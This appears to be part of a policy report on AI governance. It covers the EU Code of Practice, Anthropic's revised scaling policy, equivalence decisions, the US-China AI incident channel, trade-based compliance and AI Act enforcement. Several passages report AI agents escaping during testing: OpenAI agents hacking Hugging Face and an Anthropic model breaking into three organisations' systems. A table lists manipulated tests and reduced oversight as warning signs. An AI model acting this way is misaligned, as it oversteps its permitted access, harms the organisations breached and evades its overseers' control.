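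By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses has the same legal duties and faces the same fines, but it must convince the AI Office by other means and can expect more questions. The Code is therefore voluntary only in form for any developer that wants to sell in Europe. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well signatories follow it, because much of the evidence goes to the AI Office, not the public.

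#### China's commitments and the ISO standard

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed AI Safety Commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about how their models work, and support research on frontier safety. These commitments overlap with Western pledges but do not include published risk thresholds or a promise to stop. No study comparable to Stelling and colleagues' appears to have scored the signatories.

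ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI counterpart of the ISO 9001 quality standard. American and Chinese national bodies both take part in ISO and the IEC, which are international standards bodies, and China has adopted 42001 as a national standard. To comply, an organisation must assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and effects, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. Private certifiers check that it does. Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and others have obtained certificates, partly because corporate customers ask for them.

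The standard has the broadest political reach of the five instruments but covers the dangers of frontier AI the least. It sets no limit on a model's capabilities and requires no particular safety test. A company can have well-run procedures for assessing risk and still accept a very large risk.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. If a model reached a certain capability level, the company had to have matching safeguards in place or pause development and deployment. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

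The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company keeps its protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models is now only a recommendation for the industry. In exchange, Anthropic promises a public list of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally.

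Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models by then passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too crude to show that it was high. Governments had also moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Finally, no company could meet some of the higher standards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the highest level of security "currently not possible".

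Anthropic also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". This is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with companies in place of states.

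The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers saw Anthropic's policy change as a broken promise, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They also noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with outside review only in narrow circumstances.

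Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the change more favourably. A footnote in the old policy, which Anthropic had broadened in the second version, let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and that a promise it would not keep gave it a reason to deny that its models had reached the threshold. Honesty about this is an improvement, but it also supports the critics' wider case, because governments should not have counted on the industry's best-known pause commitment if it was always conditional.

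Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July. A company can rewrite its policy far faster than governments can amend a treaty. This speed is useful when the science changes, but it also means that other developers cannot rely on the policy when they decide how careful to be.

### Do soft rules bind only the willing?

The AI record supports this objection most clearly where a promise is burdensome to keep. Companies have been fairly ready to publish documents, run tests and appoint people, but they have done much less to show that their models are safe from theft, and the promise to pause did not hold under strong competition. The Chinese companies that signed in Seoul did not even publish frameworks. The same tendency appears in banking, where the EU kept an exemption it wanted and the United States rewrote a standard its banks disliked.

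Defenders of soft rules reply that such rules supply the text that legislators later make binding. Basel is good evidence, because supervisors wrote rules that had no legal force and most members then enacted them. The same has begun to happen in AI. Williams and Freund say that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Anthropic says much the same, though it has an interest in the claim. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that the developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates that framework.

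So far, though, the American laws have copied the form of the promises more than their substance. SB 53 requires a company to have a framework and follow it, but lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable and whether it would ever pause. A developer can therefore reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Anthropic now has a separate framework for complying with the law, so it can revise its more ambitious voluntary policy without changing its legal obligations.

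Basel had an advantage partly because the supervisors who wrote the standard could turn it into law in their own countries. They had also agreed on a number that other supervisors could check. In Seoul, governments collected promises from companies, and each company then chose its own thresholds. A soft standard for frontier AI would have a better chance of becoming law if regulators drafted it and included a specific test, a deadline for national rules and published grades for each country.

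The United States and China could both join the grading exercise without accepting any outside authority, as they already do in banking. But either government could still refuse to enact a rule that held back its own developers.

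## Equivalence decisions and direct deals with the United States and China

A government that cannot get the United States or China to adopt a common rule can still make an equivalence decision, which is a revocable finding that the other country's different rules achieve the same result. The EU has made hundreds of these decisions in finance and uses a similar procedure for personal data. The two leading developer states took a different approach in 2026. Without comparing their rules, they began a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents.

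### How an equivalence decision works

Under EU law, a clearing house in Chicago that wants European banks as customers needs two approvals, one for US rules and one for the clearing house itself. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a financial trade and pays one side if the other defaults, so its failure could hurt many banks at once.

1. The US regulator or the industry asks the European Commission to assess the American rules. Nobody has a right to a decision, and the Commission can also start without a request.
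2. The Commission compares results instead of wording, often with advice from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. It asks whether the US rules are binding, whether they protect against the same dangers as well as EU rules do, and whether US supervisors enforce them.
3. The Commission puts a draft to a committee of member states and then adopts the decision. It can add conditions or an expiry date.
4. The clearing house applies to ESMA, which also needs a cooperation agreement with the US regulator.
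5. Once ESMA recognises it, the clearing house can serve EU banks while mainly following US rules.
6. The Commission keeps the decision under review. It can amend it, repeal it or let it expire without US consent.

Unlike mutual recognition, an equivalence decision needs only one government, so the EU could make one about US frontier AI rules without approval from the president or the Senate. But an equivalence decision can only accept rules that already exist. It may encourage a country to regulate by giving its companies easier access to a market, but it can't compel a country that prefers not to.

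#### Clearing houses

One side makes the equivalence decision, but the two sides often bargain over it first. The European Commission and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission argued for about three years over how much collateral clearing houses should collect. EU rules required enough to cover two days of price movements, while US rules required enough for only one. But American clearing houses collected collateral from each customer separately, while European ones could first offset customers' opposite positions against each other.

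Suppose two customers hold opposite positions, and each position needs €10 million in collateral to cover one day. The American clearing house collects €20 million, while a European one that offsets the positions collects nothing, however many days it has to cover. The American rule looked weaker but could produce more collateral, so the regulators had to compare results.

The Commission and the US regulator reached a compromise in February 2016, and the Commission adopted its decision the next month. American clearing houses could keep the one-day collateral rule for customers, but had to hold enough collateral to cover two days for some of their members' own trades. The US regulator also made it easier for European clearing houses to serve Americans. AI rules would be harder to compare, because safety has no common measure like the amount of collateral.

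An equivalence decision can be difficult to withdraw, as Britain's case shows. After Brexit, the EU gave British clearing houses a temporary equivalence decision because London cleared most euro interest-rate swaps and EU banks could not quickly move that business. The Commission has extended the decision repeatedly, including an extension in January 2025 that runs until June 2028. If European companies come to depend as heavily on American frontier models, the Commission may find an AI equivalence decision just as hard to end.

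#### The Swiss stock exchange

Since 2018, the EU has required investment firms to trade many shares on an EU exchange or on a foreign exchange that the Commission has found equivalent. Investors traded many Swiss companies' shares in both the EU and Switzerland, so the Zurich exchange needed an equivalence decision. In December 2017 the Commission gave it one for a single year, although it gave exchanges in the United States, Hong Kong and Australia decisions with no end date.

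The Commission tied renewal to progress on a much broader treaty about Switzerland's relationship with the EU. It extended the decision by six months and then, with the treaty still unsigned, let it lapse on 30 June 2019, although Swiss supervision had not worsened.

Switzerland had prepared for this, and from 1 July it barred EU exchanges from trading Swiss shares. Because those shares no longer traded in the EU, the EU rule no longer stopped European firms from buying them in Zurich, and much of the trading moved there. Switzerland avoided most of the harm, but few countries would have such a convenient countermeasure.

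The Commission can also withdraw equivalence for technical reasons. In July 2019 it repealed decisions on credit rating agencies in five countries, including Canada and Australia, because their rules had not kept up with stricter EU requirements. A frontier developer could plan for that kind of withdrawal by watching how the two sets of rules changed, but not for losing access because of a dispute over tariffs or farm products.

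### Two annulments and a third attempt in data protection

Under EU law, companies can send personal data freely to a country whose protections are "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Commission has approved arrangements for American companies that promise to follow a set of privacy rules. The EU's Court of Justice has struck down two of these arrangements.

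| Arrangement | Commission decision | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | July 2000 | Struck down in October 2015 |
| Privacy Shield | July 2016 | Struck down in July 2020 |
| Data Privacy Framework | July 2023 | General Court upheld it in September 2025 |

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, brought the complaint behind both defeats. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, Schrems objected to Facebook sending his data to the United States. In the first case, the Court of Justice found that US authorities could get general access to the contents of people's communications and that Europeans had no effective legal remedy. More than 4,000 companies were using Safe Harbour, and the court gave them no transition period.

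Privacy Shield added an ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The court found that the ombudsperson was not independent enough and could not issue binding orders to intelligence agencies. It also found that US surveillance law allowed more access than was strictly necessary. Companies then relied mainly on standard contracts, which were legally risky. In 2023 Ireland's data regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for continuing to send Facebook users' data to the United States under such contracts.

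The present framework depends on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022. The order limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and led to a Data Protection Review Court whose rulings bind the intelligence agencies. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, argued that the review court was not independent and that US agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. On 3 September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected both arguments. It held that judges could review bulk collection afterwards, and that the rules on appointing and removing the review court's members protected their independence.

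The General Court assessed US law as it stood in July 2023. In January 2025, Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which helps oversee the new safeguards. The court left it to the Commission to monitor such changes and to suspend or amend its decision if necessary. Latombe appealed in October 2025 to the Court of Justice, which had struck down the framework's two predecessors.

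An AI equivalence decision could be just as fragile if it relied on an executive order. The next president could revoke the order, and a European court could overturn the Commission's finding even if both governments wanted to keep it. A statute with an independent enforcer would give developers a safer basis for planning.

### California's equivalence clause

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, already contains an equivalence clause that covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The federal rule must also aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but it need not require reports to be sent to California.

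A developer tells the office that it intends to follow the designated federal rule. As long as it follows that rule, it complies with California's reporting duty. Breaking the federal rule also violates California law. The developer can return to California's procedure at any time. The office must revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the test.

The clause can therefore give legal force to voluntary federal guidance. A developer may be free to ignore the guidance elsewhere in the country, but if it chooses to comply in California by following the guidance, the state can penalise it for falling short. Treaty parties that want to accept a non-party's voluntary standards could adopt a similar clause.

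SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and still binds developers. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft federal legislation to override them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so only Congress or a court could remove California's clause. The more immediate problem is that there are few federal rules to designate. The White House's voluntary framework for early access to models was still unpublished in September, so nobody could judge whether it was equivalent.

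### What an EU finding on US rules would have to show

The EU's AI Act has no procedure for declaring another country's frontier rules equivalent, so European legislators would first have to create one. A finding about the United States would then have to show that:

1. US law binds every developer whose models would face the EU's strictest duties.
2. Those developers reduce the same severe risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, to a similar level.
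3. A public authority independent of the developers can demand evidence, test models and impose penalties.
4. The EU's AI Office promptly receives incident reports and enough test evidence to check the finding.
5. The Commission can suspend the finding, and developers must then follow EU rules in full.

Current federal policy fails the first line because developers can decline to take part. The federal testing centre has some of the skills that the third line requires but cannot penalise anyone. California comes closer, and the Commission could assess it separately if the AI rules, like EU data law, allowed it to assess part of a country. But SB 53 lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, so the Commission would struggle to show that the law as a whole met the second line. The Commission could more easily accept California's incident reports than its safety rules.

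China would face the same five tests. It has binding rules and an authority with power over public services. But its checks focus on the content models produce, and nothing suggests it would routinely send test evidence to the EU.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* describes this as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI up to then. The Geneva dialogue did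 not continue under the next US administration.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume official talks on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two powers had gone more than two years without them.

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng held the first meeting in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China's commerce ministry later confirmed that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

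After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced the dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The two statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and China's State Council calls it AI. The White House also said the next exchange would take place by November, while the State Council said it would take place in November.

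The two militaries are working on a separate arrangement for crisis communications. Both governments agreed to speed up this work, and China said they would sign a memorandum on it, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. This could also matter for AI incidents, since an attack by a malfunctioning system might reach the armed forces before anyone knew its cause.

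In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be new, because American and Chinese government testers have no established way to compare methods.

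#### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but how much further is unclear because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The second phrase would leave out many smaller uses of force.

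China's account is more general. In the Xinhua readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for more communication on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The readout mentions neither an agreement on military decisions nor the incident channel. Bessent's version is best treated as one side's description of a conversation until China confirms it or the two governments publish a text.

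Some outlets also reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's story, attributes this to an NBC interview in which Trump added that they had not discussed a definition. Neither Xinhua's readout nor Bessent's account to CNBC mentions such an agreement. Even if Trump used those words, nobody could comply with guardrails that the leaders had not defined.

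Ordoñez (2026) reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* that Trump offered few results when he returned. Neither Xinhua's readout nor Bessent's interview mentioned a new session of the AI dialogue or a working channel. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

#### What the channel leaves undefined

In July 2026, around 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. If a similar group of agents broke into a Chinese cloud company, the US and Chinese governments would still face at least three problems despite the agreement to create an incident channel.

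The United States and China have not said what triggers a warning. Bessent's September proposal covered threats to national security, but the published statements refer only to "incidents", a word the White House did not define, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. US officials could treat a break-in as an ordinary crime and issue no warning, while Chinese officials treated it as an attack.

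EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements also do not identify who would staff the channel to send and receive warnings. Bessent has led the talks, but the Treasury does not run cyber defence. The developer would probably know about an incident before any official did, so without a rule requiring it to tell its own government quickly, the US official on duty might have nothing to send.

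The governments have not said what would happen after an alert. China might want the agents' records, technical help removing the agents, or proof that OpenAI had shut them down. The United States might be willing to say only that the attack was unintended. Even a warning that limited would be useful if China believed it and therefore did not retaliate.

### Can a pact work without trust?

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), Shlomit Wagman argues that the United States and China can agree to slow down in dangerous conditions even if they never trust each other. Neither country gains from losing control of an AI system or from AI that enables a catastrophic biological or cyber attack, she argues, so they could cooperate on those dangers while still disagreeing about censorship, surveillance and military uses. Wagman is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School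 and once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body described earlier.

Wagman would have the two sides agree in advance on warning signs rather than a permanent speed limit. One such sign could be a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than the safeguards against it, each side would slow or pause specified work before reaching that capability. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims instead to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that each government prefers to comply.

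The race table from earlier shows how this could work. Each state gets 1 if both hold back, 2 if it races while the other holds back, and 0 if both race. Suppose one state cheats, and the other notices with probability *p* and starts racing as well. Cheating is then worth 2 × (1 − *p*) on average, so complying, which is worth 1, is better if *p* is above 50%. If the other state can also impose a penalty of 2, for example through trade restrictions, complying is better if *p* is above 25%.

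These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the pact does not need perfect inspection. This result depends on a state discovering cheating in time to respond. If a few months of secret work gave the cheater a decisive lead, the later penalty might not matter. False alarms are another danger, because a state that wrongly thought its rival was cheating would start racing and end the pact.

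#### What each side could check

Some of Wagman's warning signs are much easier to observe from another country than others.

| Warning sign | What a rival could check | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| A jump in computing use | Satellite images of large data centres and their power supply | Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers |
| Dangerous cyber or biological capabilities | Tests of models it can download or use online | Capabilities of unreleased models |
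| AI doing more AI research | Published company reports | Work that the company does not report |
| Attempts to manipulate tests | The behaviour of released models | Results of tests inside the company |
| Less human oversight of AI systems | Very little | Almost everything |

The United States can test many of the best Chinese models more easily than China can test American ones. Chinese developers often release their models' weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed models. Export records have also given Washington some idea of how many advanced American chips China has, but they will become less useful as China builds its own chips. Bessent has already noted that China is ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it can buy under licence.

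The warning signs that matter most for Wagman's plan are inside the companies, and neither government could check them from outside. Wagman suggests that independent evaluators working inside the companies, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has proposed, could be part of the answer. She acknowledges that they would solve the problem within a laboratory but not between rival states. Each government would still need a reason to believe the evaluators in the other country's companies.

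An incident channel requires much less. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that both sides need only admit that they share vulnerabilities. Another Chinese expert, quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue*, warned that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. The state whose system malfunctioned has a strong interest in preventing that mistake, so both sides gain from an honest warning. That interest is weaker when nobody else has noticed the incident, because a warning would reveal a failure the state could have kept secret.

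#### Reasons to expect little

Before the first meeting, the consultant Paul Triolo expected at most an agreement on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. His caution was reasonable, since the United States only proposed an alert system at that meeting. Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel at their Washington summit later that week. The harder decisions are still to come, and the US government has limited how far they can go. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". That would not rule out a hotline, but it makes a joint inspection system hard to imagine under this administration.

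Manoj Harjani, an AI governance researcher in Singapore, thinks the channel is easily within reach but doubts whether the two countries will use it effectively. He told Lim and Kok that the channel would do little to reduce competition, since companies on both sides will keep looking for an advantage. A US decision three days before the summit in Shenzhen supports his view. The Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

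Earlier hotlines between the United States and China have failed during crises. US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, which better equipment would not have prevented.

The governments could at least test the AI channel before they need it. Washington and Moscow have long exchanged hourly test messages on their nuclear hotline. An AI channel could start with one named office on each side, a weekly test message and a fixed time for replying. Neither government would have to reveal anything about its models, and each would soon know if the other had stopped answering.

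## Getting non-parties to comply: market access, supply chains and reputation

Countries that have agreed on a safety rule can put pressure on a state that refuses it. They can restrict trade with that state, as governments did for ozone-destroying chemicals, inspect its products on arrival, as they do to catch unsafe ships, or make its refusal embarrassing, as they did for landmines. Each method has changed what some non-parties do.

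### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, a treaty to cut the use of CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Companies used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol cans and air conditioners. If only some countries cut back, factories could move to the rest, so the negotiators limited trade with non-parties.

Under the current text of UNEP's *Article 4*, each party had to ban imports of the first group of chemicals from non-parties as of 1 January 1990. Amendments later banned exports to non-parties too. As Brack explains in a study of the Protocol's trade measures, the parties also listed products that contained the chemicals, and any party that did not object to the list had to stop importing those products from non-parties.

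A state could avoid these restrictions without joining. If it submitted data and the parties found that it met the Protocol's limits, they would trade with it normally. The parties applied this clause to Colombia in 1992, according to UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*. A similar clause would suit an AI treaty, because a US president could then meet the standard without the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

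Trade limits bring in outsiders only once enough countries have joined. Suppose ten similar countries would each lose 2.5 by accepting a rule and 0.6 for each country they can't trade with, and members trade only with each other. If six have joined, a seventh would regain trade worth 3.6 with the six members but lose trade worth 1.8 with the three remaining outsiders. Its net gain from trade, 1.8, is less than 2.5, so it stays out. If seven have joined, the next country would gain 4.2 and lose 1.2. Its net gain of 3.0 is more than 2.5, so it joins, and the last two have even more reason to follow.

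The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties, including every UN member, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. Countries also had reasons to join besides the trade limits. Companies developed substitutes for CFCs, and richer countries set up a fund to help poorer ones switch. The fund began with $160 million for three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined, and both did. Brack reports that even the negotiators later disagreed about how much the trade limits were meant to attract members and how much they were meant to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty.

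The parties also found a limit to what customs officers could check. They considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals. In 1993 they decided that a ban was not feasible.

An AI coalition would start from a weaker position. The United States was the largest producer of CFCs but pushed for the Montreal Protocol and joined early, so the trade limits never had to work against it. In frontier AI, the United States is the main seller outside the treaty. If a coalition banned American models, its own companies would lose products they could not easily replace.

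### Port inspections

Countries can also apply a treaty's rules to every ship that enters their ports, whether or not its home state has joined. This principle, called "no more favourable treatment", is in the main conventions on ship safety, pollution and seafarers' working conditions. It means a shipowner gains no advantage by registering a ship in a non-party state.

Most European coastal states and Canada coordinate their ship inspections under the 1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding. A shared database rates each ship by its age, type, operator, flag and past record, and riskier ships get more frequent inspections. An inspector starts with the ship's certificates. A ship from a non-party may have no treaty certificate, so the inspector must examine its condition more closely. The owner can fix minor faults later, but a ship with serious faults must stay in port until the owner repairs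 them. After several detentions, the members can ban the ship from all their ports.

Roughly 17,000 inspections a year take place under this arrangement, and about 4% end in detention. Pierre Cariou and colleagues studied inspections in Sweden between 1996 and 2001 and found about 63% fewer faults at a ship's next inspection. Some of that drop may have happened anyway, because a ship inspected at its worst will tend to look better next time. Owners can also avoid strict ports, as the owners of many old tankers carrying Russian oil do.

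The United States has responded to pressure from foreign port inspections under a treaty it never ratified, the Maritime Labour Convention, which sets minimum standards for seafarers' pay, rest and medical care. When the convention took effect in 2013, American ships risked delays in foreign ports because they had no certificates under it. The US Coast Guard therefore began offering voluntary inspections and a statement of compliance that captains could show to foreign inspectors.

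The US government could do the same for AI without changing its position on treaties. Its testing centre could check models against a foreign standard for developers that wanted to sell abroad. The coalition would still need inspectors who could examine models that arrived without a report from the centre.

### The landmine ban

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The convention contains no trade sanctions against non-parties, so its influence on them comes mainly from stigma.

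More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. About 40 have stopped, and around a dozen still make them or reserve the right to. Parties to the Mine Ban Convention have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. According to *Landmine Monitor*, a yearbook that campaign groups publish, non-parties held about 160 million mines in 1999 and now hold fewer than 50 million.

| Non-party | Estimated stockpile | What it has done |
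|---|---|---|
| United States | About 3 million | Stopped exports in 1992 and production in 1997, but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024 |
| China | About 5 million, down from an estimated 110 million | Destroyed many older mines and stopped most exports |
| Russia | About 26 million | Has used mines heavily in Ukraine since 2022 |

China accounts for nearly all of the fall in non-parties' stockpiles, and stigma probably explains only part of it. The early figure was a rough estimate, and China destroyed many mines to comply with a different treaty, which restricts mines that detectors cannot find. US policy is better evidence for stigma, although it also shows how easily a voluntary policy can be reversed. Obama largely aligned US policy with the ban in 2014, Trump reversed this in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022.

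Stigma has not even kept all the members in the convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia and said that the security situation had changed. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the convention does not provide for suspension and a withdrawal cannot take effect during a war. About 160 parties remain.

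Governments gave up landmines most readily when their armies had little use for them. Those that left the treaty banning them had come to fear a neighbour that still used them. An AI coalition could probably shame a government or company into taking an easy precaution, such as telling others about a serious incident. It is much less likely to shame the United States or China into giving up a lead that each considers vital to its security.

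### The AI Act as a condition of sale

Among existing laws on frontier AI, the EU's AI Act comes closest to using trade to secure compliance, because it also binds foreign developers that offer their models in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), offering a model there online or as a free download is enough for the Act to apply. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before offering its model there.

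The Act's heaviest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI law. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that a model is not dangerous enough to qualify, but the Commission will not accept the developer's own safeguards as the reason.

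A company that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The maximum would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could owe €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

Companies had to start complying in August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could enforce the rules only from 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line (European Commission). The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). If those fail, it can demand documents, get access to the model, require changes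 and, in serious cases, have the model taken off the market. The Commission can also ask for source code and bring in independent experts.

These powers are hard to use because the AI Office has only a small team to check some of the world's richest companies. Agence Europe reported before enforcement began that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A panel of 60 outside experts can help them.

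#### The first cases

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents foreign providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. He describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and says it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

The hardest cases so far concern AI agents that escaped during testing last summer. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three other organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and made formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies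 monitor the use of their models.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing two investigations and could open them in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

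Any fine is probably a long way off. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as the closest precedent. That law's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months but didn't fine it €120 million until December 2025. At the same pace, a case opened this month would end around December 2028, by which time the companies will have replaced the models involved several times.

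### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes apply EU rules to their products everywhere because making two versions is more trouble. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Other governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own exporters already follow them.

Bradford lists five conditions for the effect. Frontier AI meets some of them better than others.

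| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The EU market is too large to abandon | Mostly: it has about 450 million people, but the largest developers earn much of their revenue elsewhere |
| The EU can enforce its rules | Partly: the powers are strong, but the AI Office is small and has not fined a developer |
| The EU's rules are stricter than others | Yes, for the most capable models |
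| The regulated activity cannot easily move away | Yes for sales, because the law follows the customer; no for research |
| Separate versions are impractical | It depends on the duty |

The last condition matters most for the design of a rule. A developer usually trains one large model and sells it around the world. If EU law makes the developer test that model for help with biological weapons or protect its weights from theft, the test results and the protection apply outside Europe too. But the developer can easily add a label, a filter or a longer delay for European users alone. A coalition that wants its rules to spread should therefore apply them to training, testing and security where it can.

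Some evidence points to a Brussels effect in AI. Most large US developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, and the safety work they do under it applies to models they also sell elsewhere. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign providers to name a local representative, as EU law does. But this similarity does not prove that South Korea copied the EU, and several developers had published safety frameworks before the EU's requirements took effect.

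Chatham House concludes that the effect "has yet to materialize in AI". It finds that many governments that might have followed the EU have moved away from strict regulation or turned to Washington or Beijing, because they want investment more than comprehensive rules. This conclusion is convincing for governments but less so for companies, which can change how they test a model even if no country outside the EU copies the AI Act.

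A better test would compare what developers did for customers outside Europe before and after the duties began in August 2025. Researchers would also need to separate the Act's influence from that of California's law, customers' demands and the companies' own fear of an accident. Until someone does this, signatures on the Code are evidence that companies want to sell in Europe, but only weak evidence that Europe has made them safer elsewhere.

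### Who controls the supplies for making chips

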